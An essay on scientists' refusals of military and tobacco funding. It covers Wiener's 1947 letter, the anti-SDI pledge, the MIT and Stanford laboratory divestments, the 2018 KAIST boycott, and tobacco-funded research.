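Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whose ideas about communication and control had been useful in the war, made his refusal public. A researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company had asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener (1947) turned him down in *A Scientist Rebels*, a letter published in *The Atlantic*. He argued that since the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent. He thought guided missiles could only be used to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and said he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

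Wiener knew that his refusal would not stop the missile. With enough effort, the company could get the paper from the government organisation it belonged to, so he called his protest "pro forma". He was pleased that the paper was hard to find, because this gave him an occasion to raise the moral question. He also drew other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could decide for themselves if they received similar requests. His promise about future work could have hindered the military more, because it could not look up results he had kept to himself.

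*The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* (Strand) reports that Wiener's refusal made national news, as did his decision that January to cancel a talk at an MIT symposium on calculating machines because the military was paying for it. But few scientists seem to have followed him. That April, in *Pure Science*, a column in a socialist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use. Fenwick thought most scientists were happy with their new public esteem and unexpected pay rises. This is one columnist's impression, but Fenwick sympathised with Wiener and had reason to report a movement if he had seen one.

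### The pledge against Star Wars

The campus protests of 1969 led some universities to give up their defence laboratories, but individual researchers could still take military money. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, partly with lasers and other weapons in space. Critics called it Star Wars. Two years later the SDI's science office began recruiting university researchers and received about three thousand inquiries.

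James Ionson, who ran the office, told university researchers in March 1985 that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" and "influence the Congress to be more generous in funding the program". Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reports that MIT's president, Paul Gray, publicly objected to this attempt to use universities as political instruments. He insisted that SDI research at MIT should not count as the institute's endorsement, but he didn't forbid the research.

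Two young physicists with ties to Cornell University, Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, drafted a petition rejecting SDI money. When they learned that John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois were circulating a similar one, the four joined forces. In the shortened text reproduced by the American Physical Society, the signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous". They warned that researchers who took part would lend their institution's name to a programme of doubtful scientific value just as its backers were seeking prestigious partners to win support in Congress. They promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to refuse too.

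By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. They included the Nobel laureates Philip Anderson, Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, Carlo Rubbia and Steven Weinberg. The article also reports that majorities had signed in 59 physics research departments, as the organisers defined them. The final total was about 7,200.

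The number of signatures doesn't measure how much the signers gave up. A laser physicist who signed might have lost a large contract, while a theorist who studied the early universe probably had no chance of getting one. Scientists in industrial and government laboratories risked much more, because they had little control over who funded their work and signing the pledge might have meant promising to resign. About a dozen scientists, including Anderson, therefore sponsored a separate letter for laboratory staff, which asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research but didn't require signers to refuse anything.

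### What physicists thought

Petitions attract people who already agree with them, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group opposed to SDI, paid for a poll of 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. The physicists' views differed from one part of the programme to another.

| Question | Critical of SDI | Favourable to SDI |
|---|---|---|
| Is SDI a step in the wrong or the right direction? | 54% | 29% |
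| Should the United States deploy it? | 62% | 23% |
| Should the United States test it? | 49% | 43% |
| Should basic laboratory research on it go ahead? | 21% | 77% |

Physicists therefore opposed building the system much more than studying it. More of them approved than disapproved of other new weapons, such as the Trident submarine and the cruise missile, so support for the pledge didn't come from a general objection to military work. Signers also went further than most physicists by refusing money even for basic research, which 77 per cent of physicists favoured. An unsure physicist could reasonably assume that most colleagues thought SDI was a mistake. But she had much less reason to think they would disapprove if she took SDI money for a laboratory experiment. Bicchieri's account of a norm requires this belief about colleagues' disapproval, which the pollsters didn't ask about.

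SDI officials played the pledge down. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the programme's director, said he had noted the physicists' "strong feelings", but believed that only a small percentage of people in technical and engineering fields had signed. He added that very little of SDI's work was basic research. Both points weaken the case that the pledge slowed the programme, because an organisation that mainly needs engineers to build sensors and interceptors can manage without most of the country's physics professors. Supporters of SDI also formed a rival group, though it had only about 90 members, roughly half of them physicists.

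### Where the money went

The spending figures support Worden. *The Iron Triangle*, a book chapter that Weapons and Warfare reprinted without naming its author, puts SDI spending from March 1983 to June 1986 at $7.6 billion. Private contractors and federal laboratories received 95 per cent of it, and universities 2.3 per cent, in contracts averaging $1 million. The reprint gives no source for these figures, and the total looks high. Congress appropriated about $4.7 billion for fiscal 1985 and 1986 combined, and SDI took over roughly $1 billion of older programmes, so the $7.6 billion may include commitments for later years. The percentages are best treated as approximate.

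If these figures are roughly right, universities received about $175 million, or some 175 contracts. The programme had received about three thousand inquiries, so it could have lost most of the people who asked and still filled every contract. Even if the pledge had halved what universities would otherwise have received, it would have shifted only about 2 per cent of SDI's spending, and contractors could have done some of that work instead.

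The low share isn't evidence that the boycott succeeded, either. Spending in this period began two years before the pledge, and a programme with little basic research would have spent little at universities anyway.

*Physics Today* observed in 1986 that the Pentagon, including SDI, was funding a growing share of physics research even as more physicists signed petitions. Donald Hicks, a senior defence official, had told a Senate committee that he was "not particularly interested" in funding people who spoke out against the department's aims, even for basic research. Physicists who signed therefore risked losing other military grants. That risk made their signatures more credible, but it also gave people with doubts a reason to keep quiet.

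### Prestige and Congress

The pledge probably did some harm to SDI's reputation, which was the organisers' main target. Ionson had hoped to show Congress that universities supported the programme. That would have been very hard after May 1986, when majorities in 59 physics departments were on record as refusing its money. SDI officials also did not attend an evening session on the programme and physics at the American Physical Society's meeting in April 1986. Worden said they had decided among themselves to stay away because it looked like "an occasion to beat up on SDI".

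Congress also gave SDI much less than Reagan requested. Physics Today's *SDI*, published in January 1987, sets out the requests and appropriations.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $2.00 billion | $1.62 billion | 19% |
| 1986 | $4.01 billion | $3.11 billion | 22% |
| 1987 | $5.41 billion | $3.53 billion | 35% |

Congress was already sceptical when the 1985 fiscal year began in October 1984, before anyone had signed the pledge. The largest cut to the administration's request came after the pledge had attracted national attention, but by then the administration was also asking for much more. The amount Congress approved still more than doubled in two years.

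There were many other reasons to cut SDI. The former defence secretary James Schlesinger blamed its troubles on technology, strategy, money and, above all, politics. A panel of leading programmers judged it virtually impossible to write software that would work reliably the first time it was used in a nuclear war. Officials told the Senate that putting the system into space might take 2,000 shuttle launches, which would take 125 years at NASA's planned maximum of 16 a year. Even some conservative supporters wanted simpler ground-based defences instead, because they thought voters wouldn't accept another decade of feasibility studies.

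*A Shield in Space?* (Lakoff and York 1989) emphasises that Reagan launched SDI without consulting his cabinet, congressional leaders or the usual technical experts. SDI therefore lacked the coalition that protects most large military programmes, and as Reagan's popularity declined, it became vulnerable to everyone he had bypassed, including scientists. In May 1986, 49 senators signed a letter complaining that SDI's budget was growing faster than its technology was advancing. Physicists had been making similar criticisms for years, and their refusal to take SDI money may have made senators take them more seriously.

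But it is difficult to separate the effect of the refusal from that of the criticism. A year earlier, the Union of Concerned Scientists had collected signatures against SDI from 54 Nobel laureates and 700 members of the National Academy of Sciences, without asking them to turn down money. The pledge added evidence that thousands of researchers would accept some inconvenience for their opinion. That probably strengthened the opposition, but the budget figures do not show that it was decisive. Later presidents scaled the programme back and then expanded it, and the United States eventually spent more than $100 billion on missile defence.

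### The objection from academic freedom

Some scientists who disliked SDI also opposed the boycott. Ruina shared many of the signers' worries about the programme's goals, but argued in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* that researchers shouldn't press one another to refuse a sponsor for political reasons. Academics' judgements of each other's work decide who gets published and promoted, and Ruina feared that colleagues would damage a fragile institution if they also judged whether a researcher's cause was just. The physicist Arno Penzias refused to sign the Union of Concerned Scientists' statement because he thought it dishonest to use his scientific credentials to take a position on a research programme he hadn't studied.

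Ruina's objection is strongest in the departments where the pledge had the most support. An untenured physicist who wanted SDI money in one of the 59 departments would have known that most of the people deciding her future had publicly rejected it. That could have affected her choice even if nobody threatened her. Signers could reply that they had promised only to restrain themselves, and that Hicks was proposing to use government money to punish opinions, which is a more direct threat to academic freedom. Both replies are fair, but a professional norm created by refusal would still involve some of the peer pressure that worried Ruina.

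The signers also had to decide how far to speak as scientists and how far as citizens. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, argues that the way they presented their case helped them to challenge military funding of universities while keeping an identity that suited the institutions they worked in. The pledge combined a technical judgement that the programme was unsound with a political one that it was dangerous. Physicists had special authority on the technical question, but the technical objection limited the norm they were defending, because it gave them no reason to refuse money for a weapon that would work.

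### Two careers in arms control

The pledge had a lasting effect on two of its organisers, Wright and Gronlund. They wrote press releases and held press conferences for the campaign, and found their training useful in public debate. Both left conventional physics for arms control, and from 1992 they worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT. Physics Today's *Arms Control Experts Blend Idealism and Technical Know-How* (1999) describes how they used published data to model North Korean missiles and to criticise President Clinton's plans for missile defence. With a colleague, they also turned a one-off summer meeting of young American and Soviet scientists into an annual one that attracted people from China, India and Pakistan.

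Like Rotblat, they influenced the profession more through years of organised work than through their refusal. They were already interested in nuclear issues as students, so they might have taken this path without the pledge. The field was small, and grants to retrain physicists for security work helped them stay in it. Thousands of other signers continued their research.

### A boycott with one target

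In 2018 a much smaller group of researchers made a more limited demand and got an answer almost at once. KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, had opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. *The Korea Times* reported that the centre would join a global competition to develop autonomous arms, which can find and attack targets without human direction. According to Fortune (2018), local reports mentioned AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters.

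The AI researcher Toby Walsh organised a boycott of KAIST by more than 50 colleagues from 30 countries, including Bengio and Hinton. In *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to its research until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They were withholding international contacts, which a research university values, rather than refusing jobs there, and they asked one named person for a promise he could make by letter.

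Walsh announced the boycott on 4 April. The next day Shin said that KAIST did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons or "killer robots", and he later added that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The signers ended the boycott on 9 April (Conn 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*).

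Shin could make this promise without changing KAIST's plans because, by his own account, KAIST had never planned what he was ruling out. The Korea Times (2018) listed the centre's four main tasks as a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, pilot training and object tracking. Shin didn't say he would cancel any of them. Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears* quotes him as saying the centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. Walsh considered the response a success, but IFLScience reported that he doubted whether people could keep meaningful control of an autonomous submarine underwater. The promise didn't define meaningful control or give outsiders the right to inspect the work.

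Military research at KAIST grew after the boycott ended. KAIST's *History of Institute for Security Convergence* lists an agreement with the navy six weeks later, in May 2018, and an army AI centre in March 2019. The institute, a temporary body in 2018, became permanent in 2020. KAIST also won a seven-year defence AI centre and a six-year project on groups of unmanned machines. Hanwha returned in August 2020 with a three-year agreement that gave KAIST's AI students preference for internships and jobs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. KED Global reports that an army research centre with divisions for unmanned systems and AI moved to KAIST in 2023.

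None of this proves that KAIST broke its word. A university can study drones, swarms and target tracking for years without building a weapon that attacks on its own, although much of that research would help someone else build one. The boycott did get a prominent institution to accept publicly that such weapons are off limits, which gives its researchers something to cite if a sponsor asks for one. It didn't make KAIST less willing to work for the armed forces, but the signers hadn't asked for that. They won a written rule in five days, but gave up their leverage before anyone had agreed which projects the rule would stop.

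## Defence laboratories after universities withdrew

The scientists who boycotted KAIST were outsiders, but the students and professors who challenged weapons research at MIT and Stanford in 1969 belonged to the universities that owned the laboratories. Each university responded by giving up a laboratory. If Hirschman was right about critics who leave, the laboratories should then have become less open to criticism. A New York Times editorial made a similar prediction in June 1969, warning that separating the laboratories from the universities would strengthen the military-industrial complex and leave university scientists with less influence over military policy (quoted in Bridger, 2011, *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*).

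### MIT gives up its guidance laboratory

MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory designed devices that steer a craft without outside signals. They guided the Apollo astronauts to the Moon and the Navy's nuclear missiles to their targets. According to Time's *Universities*, this laboratory and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on radar and missile defence, accounted for almost 70 per cent of the $176 million MIT spent on research in fiscal 1969. Critics focused on Poseidon, a submarine missile that could send several warheads to separate targets, because they expected it to speed up the arms race.

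On 4 March 1969, students and faculty at MIT held a one-day research stoppage. *March 4* (Allen, 1970) collects the talks given around it, which the new Union of Concerned Scientists sponsored. According to a review republished by Bunk, faculty members had persuaded MIT to endorse a campus-wide day of reflection, which weakened the stoppage considerably.

Many of the student activists wanted MIT to keep the laboratories and turn them to peaceful work, as Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag (1998) acknowledge in *Draper at 25*, Draper Laboratory's own anniversary history. A panel led by William Pounds, the dean of MIT's management school, also recommended keeping both laboratories and moving them towards civilian research. MIT then adopted a policy against developing weapons for deployment, and a new committee, which laboratory staff called the morals committee, began to vet contracts. It held up the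 Instrumentation Laboratory's proposal to design the guidance system for Trident, the Navy's next missile, because of doubts that the work met the new policy.

After months of demonstrations, MIT's president, Howard Johnson, gave up on conversion in May 1970. He said that neither the laboratory nor its sponsors would accept the restriction. MIT had already renamed the laboratory after its founder, Charles Stark Draper. In 1971, after MIT had decided to divest the laboratory, the Navy put it in charge of Trident's guidance system. It became an independent non-profit company on 1 July 1973.

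The university's oversight had therefore begun to hold up Trident, and the separation removed that obstacle. This is the best evidence from MIT that withdrawing had a downside. But the committee had only delayed Trident, and nobody knows whether it would eventually have refused the work. Even if it had, other companies might have done it. Experts told the Pounds panel that if MIT stopped its research on multiple warheads, Raytheon and General Electric would continue it at a higher cost. George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, expected that closing the laboratory would make Poseidon's guidance somewhat worse but wouldn't stop the arms race.

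### Stanford sells its research institute

Stanford set up the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 to do contract research that would help the regional economy. Commercial clients didn't bring in enough money, so a new director sought military contracts. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, reports that by 1965 the government supplied 82 per cent of SRI's revenue, and that 78 per cent of that was military. The military therefore funded about 64 per cent of SRI's work, including studies of chemical weapons and of counterinsurgency in Thailand.

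On 9 April 1969 protesters occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, where Stanford did most of its own classified research, and held it for nine days. Later that month the academic senate in effect banned classified research on campus. In May the trustees decided to sell the Stanford Research Institute to itself with no restrictions on its work. Most members of a faculty-student committee had wanted the sale to rule out chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other research they found morally offensive.

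The campus ban displaced about $2 million of classified contracts. One electronics laboratory closed, and 25 of its staff moved to SRI, taking $800,000 in contracts with them. Six others went into business for themselves. Those who moved to SRI changed employers but continued their research for the armed forces.

In a poll, SRI's employees showed little sympathy for any restrictions on contracts and considerable support for breaking away from Stanford. But A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive* describes a letter to SRI's president from a "concerned SRI employee", who thought the students deserved respect and wanted Stanford to keep SRI under new research guidelines. When Stanford sold SRI without conditions, employees like this one lost a powerful potential ally.

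### What became of the laboratories

Draper Laboratory did well on its own. It worked on Trident, the Air Force's MX missile and SDI, and it opened a second building in 1984. Another chapter reprinted by Weapons and Warfare ranks it first among non-profit federal research contractors throughout the 1980s. At the height of the Apollo programme it had employed more than 2,000 people, half of them on NASA contracts. After some early cuts, it employed slightly over 2,000 again in 1988. By 1995 the number had fallen to 1,104, which Morgan and colleagues attribute to shrinking defence budgets, the end of Trident development and a law that made it harder for agencies to award contracts without competition.

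In the 25 years after the separation, 725 MIT graduate students still completed degrees while doing research at the laboratory. Leslie, whom Bridger quotes, concludes that nothing important had changed "except on paper".

SRI's revenue hardly changed in real terms between 1968 and 1981. Woodward's *SRI International, Inc* puts it at about $65 million in 1968 and $163 million in 1981, but American prices rose about 2.6 times over those years. There is also no clear sign that SRI became more military. Washington Technology's *2014 Top 100* lists $223 million in government contract revenue for SRI, of which $143 million (64 per cent) came from defence. The defence share was 78 per cent in 1965, although the two counts may not cover quite the same things.

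Changes in secrecy are harder to trace. Woodward says that classified work made up 10 per cent of SRI's research in 1969 and continued after the split, but gives no later percentage. Morgan and colleagues record Draper Laboratory's missiles, buildings and staff numbers, but not how much of its work was secret.

A laboratory that its university kept could still end up doing mostly defence work, as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory did. In 1969, according to MIT's public relations office, 40 per cent of its research was classified. It broadened into health and energy for a time in the 1970s, but by the early 1980s about a quarter of its budget came from the Strategic Defense Initiative. In 1986 a second MIT panel found that the laboratory had not followed the Pounds panel's recommendations. MIT's provost, John Deutch, blamed Washington's priorities, and MIT took no steps to give the laboratory up. In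 1992 almost 90 per cent of its programme was for the Defense Department, according to MIT News.

Separation from MIT is therefore hard to blame for Draper Laboratory's reliance on weapons work, since Lincoln Laboratory also came to rely on it under MIT's ownership. The comparison is imperfect because the two laboratories were different from the start. Lincoln mostly studied and evaluated systems, while Draper, then called the Instrumentation Laboratory, designed equipment for missiles that the Navy would deploy. That was one reason MIT kept Lincoln and gave up Draper.

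### Critics with inside knowledge

Some historians think the damage went beyond these laboratories. The chapter on Star Wars reprinted by Weapons and Warfare argues that by the 1980s the Pentagon had concentrated its research in a few specialised contractors and federal laboratories. That left fewer researchers who had to fit their views to military expectations, but also fewer qualified experts who were willing or able to criticise wasteful plans.

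A useful critic of secret weapons needs both information and independence. An engineer at a weapons contractor may know that a system won't work, but she risks her career by saying so. A professor without a security clearance can speak freely but may not know the details. Scientists who advised the government while holding university posts had some of both.

The government asked analysts at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to assess Sentinel, a planned defence against nuclear missiles, and they identified several ways in which it might fail. Joel Resnick, who worked at the laboratory, told the Pounds panel that after the analysts' briefings people generally realised Sentinel would not be effective. He thought the tie to MIT let the analysts report what they found, however the sponsor reacted. Resnick was defending his employer, but other staff made the same argument. The laboratory's record of criticising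 missile defence probably helped it to stay part of MIT.

University scientists were still criticising weapons in the 1980s, as the SDI pledge shows, and most of the famous science advisers of earlier decades also condemned SDI. But officials could ignore them more easily than before. Reagan's science adviser told scientists that the president did not want to hear from people who disagreed with the administration.

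University protests were at most one reason military money moved away from universities. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent link to a military function. Project Hindsight, the department's own review of past weapons, had already concluded that undirected basic research contributed little to them. Weapons and Warfare names both the amendment and the review as reasons for the shift, and both would have had some effect even without student protests.

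Defence budget cuts in the late 1960s and early 1970s also hurt companies that depended on military contracts, and several, including Westinghouse and Honeywell, diversified or left the field. A core of specialised contractors remained to receive the new money when spending recovered. The Defense Department's share of federal research funding rose from 44 per cent in 1979 to 63 per cent in 1987.

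The White House also removed some critics itself. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, President Eisenhower created a committee of leading scientists to advise him. When a few advisers stayed in their posts but publicly opposed President Nixon's plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner, he dismantled the whole advisory system, and they lost their positions. Bridger finds that later advisers came increasingly from military and industrial work and had less independence.

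Kistiakowsky had already resigned from his Pentagon posts. He had helped design an electronic barrier that he hoped would shorten the Vietnam War, and he left when he concluded that the military had deliberately sabotaged the project. He and a few like-minded advisers went quietly, so their departures did little to encourage others. The Pentagon also lost some of the people best placed to question its plans.

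### Selection and socialisation

Draper Laboratory and SRI may have had few critics among their own employees. During the Pounds panel's hearings, 236 employees of the Instrumentation Laboratory signed a petition supporting Poseidon. Most of the protesters were students and professors from elsewhere in the university. The separations ended the protesters' say over the laboratories but probably changed the workforce very little, so they are a poor test of what happens when dissenting employees leave.

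The laboratories' staff could have come to share a favourable view of weapons work because objectors stayed away or left (selection), or because newcomers picked up their colleagues' views (socialisation).

The linguist Noam Chomsky, a member of the Pounds panel, believed that the Instrumentation Laboratory's security clearance requirement excluded anyone who didn't accept the government's decisions about national security. He didn't doubt the honesty or competence of Lincoln's staff, but he thought they represented a limited range of opinion.

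Paul Easton, a physicist who had worked at Lincoln in 1967 and 1968, told the panel that he opposed the Vietnam War when he took the job, but told himself that missile defence was purely defensive. He and most of his group didn't believe the system would work, and they laughed at the politicians who supported it. He thought team spirit kept people there. To get on with his colleagues, he had to think well of his boss, then of his boss's boss, and so on up to the Secretary of Defense, whom he considered a maniac. In the end, he said, a person had to stop resenting the Defense Department or feel angry and ill all the time. Easton was a disenchanted former employee, and Pounds cut his testimony short. But the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who had no such grievance, described something similar at Los Alamos. His early misgivings about the bomb faded as he became absorbed in building it, and he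 didn't think of quitting when Germany surrendered.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied this process in more depth at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons in California. He had campaigned in San Francisco against such weapons, and in the late 1980s he moved to Livermore to learn how the people who made them saw their work. He had no clearance to watch them work, so he relied on interviews and on taking part in town life.

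In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), Gusterson describes some weapons scientists who were conservatives and others who were liberals, including people who had opposed the Vietnam War. Many came for the equipment, the pay and a freer atmosphere than they expected at a defence company. They shared a belief, which Gusterson calls the laboratory's central axiom, that they built nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them. Some thought this made their job more ethical than designing conventional weapons, which armies use all the time.

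Newcomers absorbed this outlook mostly through the work. They went through a long investigation to get a clearance and then could not discuss their work at home, which drew them closer to their colleagues. Designers earned respect by seeing a device through to an underground test in Nevada. Gusterson compares these tests to rites of passage and argues that a successful test also strengthened the scientists' confidence that people could control such weapons.

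Protesters blockaded Livermore's gates in the early 1980s, and police arrested more than a thousand of them. Many scientists considered the protesters emotional and badly informed, while many protesters believed the scientists were in denial. Gusterson rejected the idea of denial and thought each group had learned its own way of reasoning and feeling about the bomb.

Protest had also brought staff together at MIT's laboratory. In 1969 signs there read "Doc Draper forever, SDS Never!", referring to Students for a Democratic Society, a radical group. In 1983 campaigners got a proposed ban on nuclear weapons work in the city of Cambridge onto the ballot. Draper's board decided to fight it, partly to show employees that their work mattered to the country, and staff campaigned actively against it. Voters rejected the ban by 60 per cent to 40. Bridger argues that even if protest didn't change the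 decisions of researchers at MIT and Livermore, it forced them to face what their work was for, which many veterans of the Manhattan Project wished someone had made them do.

The laboratories now publicly present military work as a source of pride. In Draper's *50 Years as an Independent Engineering Innovation Nonprofit* (2023), the chief executive writes that "National security is our mission". SRI's *Delivering the technologies that keep America safe* marks the institute's eightieth year by celebrating its contributions to defence. These statements are good evidence of what managers want recruits to value, but we can infer little from them about what employees think.

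Gusterson's account shows that a weapons laboratory can develop a shared defence of its work without hiring only hawks. It can't show how much selection contributed, because people who thought nuclear weapons were wrong had mostly never applied, and he interviewed people who had stayed. To separate selection from changes of mind, a researcher would have to follow the same recruits over time. Suppose a laboratory hires 100 people, 40 of whom have doubts, and five years later 80 remain and only 10 of them have doubts. If all 20 who left had doubts, 10 of the remaining doubters must have changed their minds. If those who left were typical recruits, only 8 of them had doubts, and 22 of the remaining doubters must have changed their minds.

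A doubter who stays keeps a dissenting view in the laboratory if its staff's views are mainly the result of selection. If they are mainly the result of socialisation, she may lose her doubts within a few years, as Weisskopf did, unless enough colleagues who share those doubts also stay.

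## Tobacco and fossil fuel science

Tobacco and oil companies kept most of their internal arguments secret, as weapons laboratories still do, until lawsuits, leaks and journalists exposed their files. Researchers can now compare what company scientists told managers with what the companies told the public. Tobacco is also the clearest case of a whole profession coming to reject an industry's money.

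### How health researchers came to refuse tobacco money

In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer mounted, the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, had persuaded them to support science rather than shun it. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the companies used grants to amplify scientists who doubted the link. Honest scientists could be useful to them too. A sound study of inherited causes of lung cancer, for example, helped a company argue that the question was still open.

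Universities went on taking tobacco money for decades. In December 2000 the University of Nottingham accepted £3.8 million from British American Tobacco (BAT) for a centre on corporate responsibility. Richard Smith, who edited the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) and held an unpaid chair at Nottingham, asked his readers whether he should resign from it. A majority said yes, and he left in 2001, but Nottingham kept the money.

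A big funder had more leverage than one professor. In 2004 Cancer Research UK, a leading sponsor of British health research, agreed a protocol with Universities UK, which represents the universities. *Conflicted and confused?* quotes the protocol, in which the universities declined to support an industry whose products "caused serious damage to health". The protocol does not mention other industries with comparable effects. Many university policies state only that the university takes no tobacco research money, so it is unclear whether the university may accept a donation or a scholarship from a tobacco company.

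By then tobacco money was already unusual in some fields. Two posters at a scientific society's meeting in October 2004 acknowledged support from Philip Morris, the only such cases in the society's three years of meetings. In *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*, Hedley (2004) published a statement of regret endorsed by the society's executive committee.

Most journals acted later. *PLoS Medicine* announced in *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers* (2010) that it would stop considering papers with tobacco company support, and the BMJ followed in 2013. *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* announced a similar rule in Japan in January 2018. *The New International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health (IJERPH) Policy*, published that November, went further by also excluding authors who accept tobacco money for any part of their research costs or salary.

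### Arguments over the bans

Supporters of the bans point to the companies' long record of deception and to signs that their money still affects research results. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 review of 94 publications on e-cigarettes. Among studies with no financial conflict of interest, 95.1 per cent found potential harm, compared with 7.7 per cent of those the tobacco industry had funded. Some of this gap may arise because companies prefer to compare e-cigarettes with ordinary cigarettes, while independent researchers ask whether e-cigarettes do any harm at all. Either way, someone who read only the industry's studies would get a misleading picture.

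Opponents reply that readers should judge a study by its methods. In 2003, the epidemiologist James Enstrom and a colleague published a partly tobacco-funded study in the BMJ that found no significant link between a spouse's smoking and a non-smoker's risk of death. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom complained that he had then spent four years answering false statements by Stanton Glantz, an anti-smoking campaigner at the same university.

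A University of Alberta epidemiologist made a related complaint in *Warning*, writing that activists had tried to shut his group down. He studied whether smokers who won't give up nicotine should switch to smokeless tobacco, which he considered about 99 per cent less harmful. His objection is harder to dismiss than Enstrom's, because more smokers could die if a ban discouraged such research.

The Japanese policy concedes part of the opponents' case by stating that refusing these papers involves social justice, which people would not regard as a scientific reason. The bans therefore express a moral norm as well as a judgement about quality.

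Smith resigned his professorship over tobacco money, but two years later, as editor of the BMJ, he published Enstrom's paper and argued that a ban on tobacco-funded research would be anti-scientific. The BMJ reversed that position a decade later. The best reply to his argument is that reviewers can check only the papers a company lets them see, and Philip Morris had stopped at least one important paper from being published.

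### How the companies got round refusal

Companies didn't need universities for laboratory work. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered*, a study of documents released in litigation, describes how Philip Morris tested smoke on cells and rodents at its own facilities in Germany and Belgium. In March 1994 the company's lawyers commissioned a report from six toxicologists, who concluded that cigarette ingredients were "not hazardous under the conditions of use". By 1997 Philip Morris had joined two American toxicology societies to help its scientists present and publish such findings. A company with its own laboratories still needs places to present and publish its results, so refusals by journals and conferences can hurt it more than refusals by university departments.

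According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, the tobacco industry also created an international programme of scientific consultants to shape opinion about second-hand smoke. People who take the industry's money but aren't its employees can still publish in some journals. *Nicotine and Tobacco Research*, a specialist journal, doesn't publish work by tobacco company employees, but *Tobacco Control Continues to Work as Smoking Prevalence Declines*, a 2022 letter, urged it to exclude others who take the industry's money as well.

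The companies had also used research bodies with neutral names, such as the Center for Indoor Air Research, which had helped fund Enstrom's study. The 1998 settlement between the companies and American states, not scientists' disapproval, dissolved three of these bodies. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, barred the companies from re-creating them in any form.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

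On 13 September 2017 Derek Yach, who had led the World Health Organization's work on tobacco, announced a new charity called the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World (*Where There’s Smoke, There’s Fire* examines how the press covered it). Philip Morris International promised the foundation $80 million a year for 12 years, almost $1 billion. The foundation planned to fund research on ending smoking, including by replacing cigarettes with less harmful products, which the company was beginning to sell.

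Public health organisations refused almost at once to work with the foundation. The World Health Organization (WHO) rejected it in 2017. *Heated tobacco products* reports that in January 2018 the deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health declared that they would not work with it, because they regarded its money as tobacco money. According to *Public health round-up*, the foundation proposed a partnership to the WHO in early 2019, and the director-general turned it down and advised governments to do the same. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, which is strongly hostile to the foundation, says that nearly all official bodies and credible charities kept away, and that they objected to the source of the money, not to particular proposals.

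The foundation still found people to fund. In 2020 a British general practice journal published a doctor's article on the pandemic's effect on smoking. The doctor stated that neither he nor his research centre had received tobacco industry money. A *Correction* (2021) disclosed that the centre had received grants from the foundation, though not for that article. Because the centre's link to Philip Morris International ran through the foundation, a journal that checked only for payments from cigarette makers could easily have missed it.

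Philip Morris International cut its contributions and ended the 12-year agreement early, in 2023, with a final grant of $122.5 million. The next year the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and said it would take no more money from the tobacco or nicotine industry. The boycott probably contributed to this outcome by denying the foundation the respectable partners it wanted, but the company could also have decided that the money would be more useful elsewhere in its business.

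### Victor DeNoble and Jeffrey Wigand

Philip Morris hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble in 1980 to look for a nicotine substitute that would satisfy smokers with less strain on the heart. He and his colleague Paul Mele let rats press a lever for injections of nicotine. The rats kept pressing, a standard sign that a drug can be addictive. The two scientists also identified a compound of the kind the company wanted, which seemed to affect the brain as nicotine does without affecting the heart.

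Smokers and their families were suing tobacco companies, and DeNoble's rat experiments would have given the plaintiffs good evidence. In 1983 Philip Morris made him withdraw a paper that a journal had already accepted. In April 1984 it closed his laboratory, and a confidentiality agreement prevented him from discussing the work.

Ten years later, Philip Morris told a federal advisory committee that a substance's addictiveness was largely a matter of opinion, and that smoking could not be addictive because it doesn't intoxicate people. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* finds that the company's scientists held a milder view. A 1995 slide deck describes nicotine as only one of several causes of smoking. This was partly right, since DeNoble had found that another chemical in smoke strengthened nicotine's effect, but it also served the company's interests.

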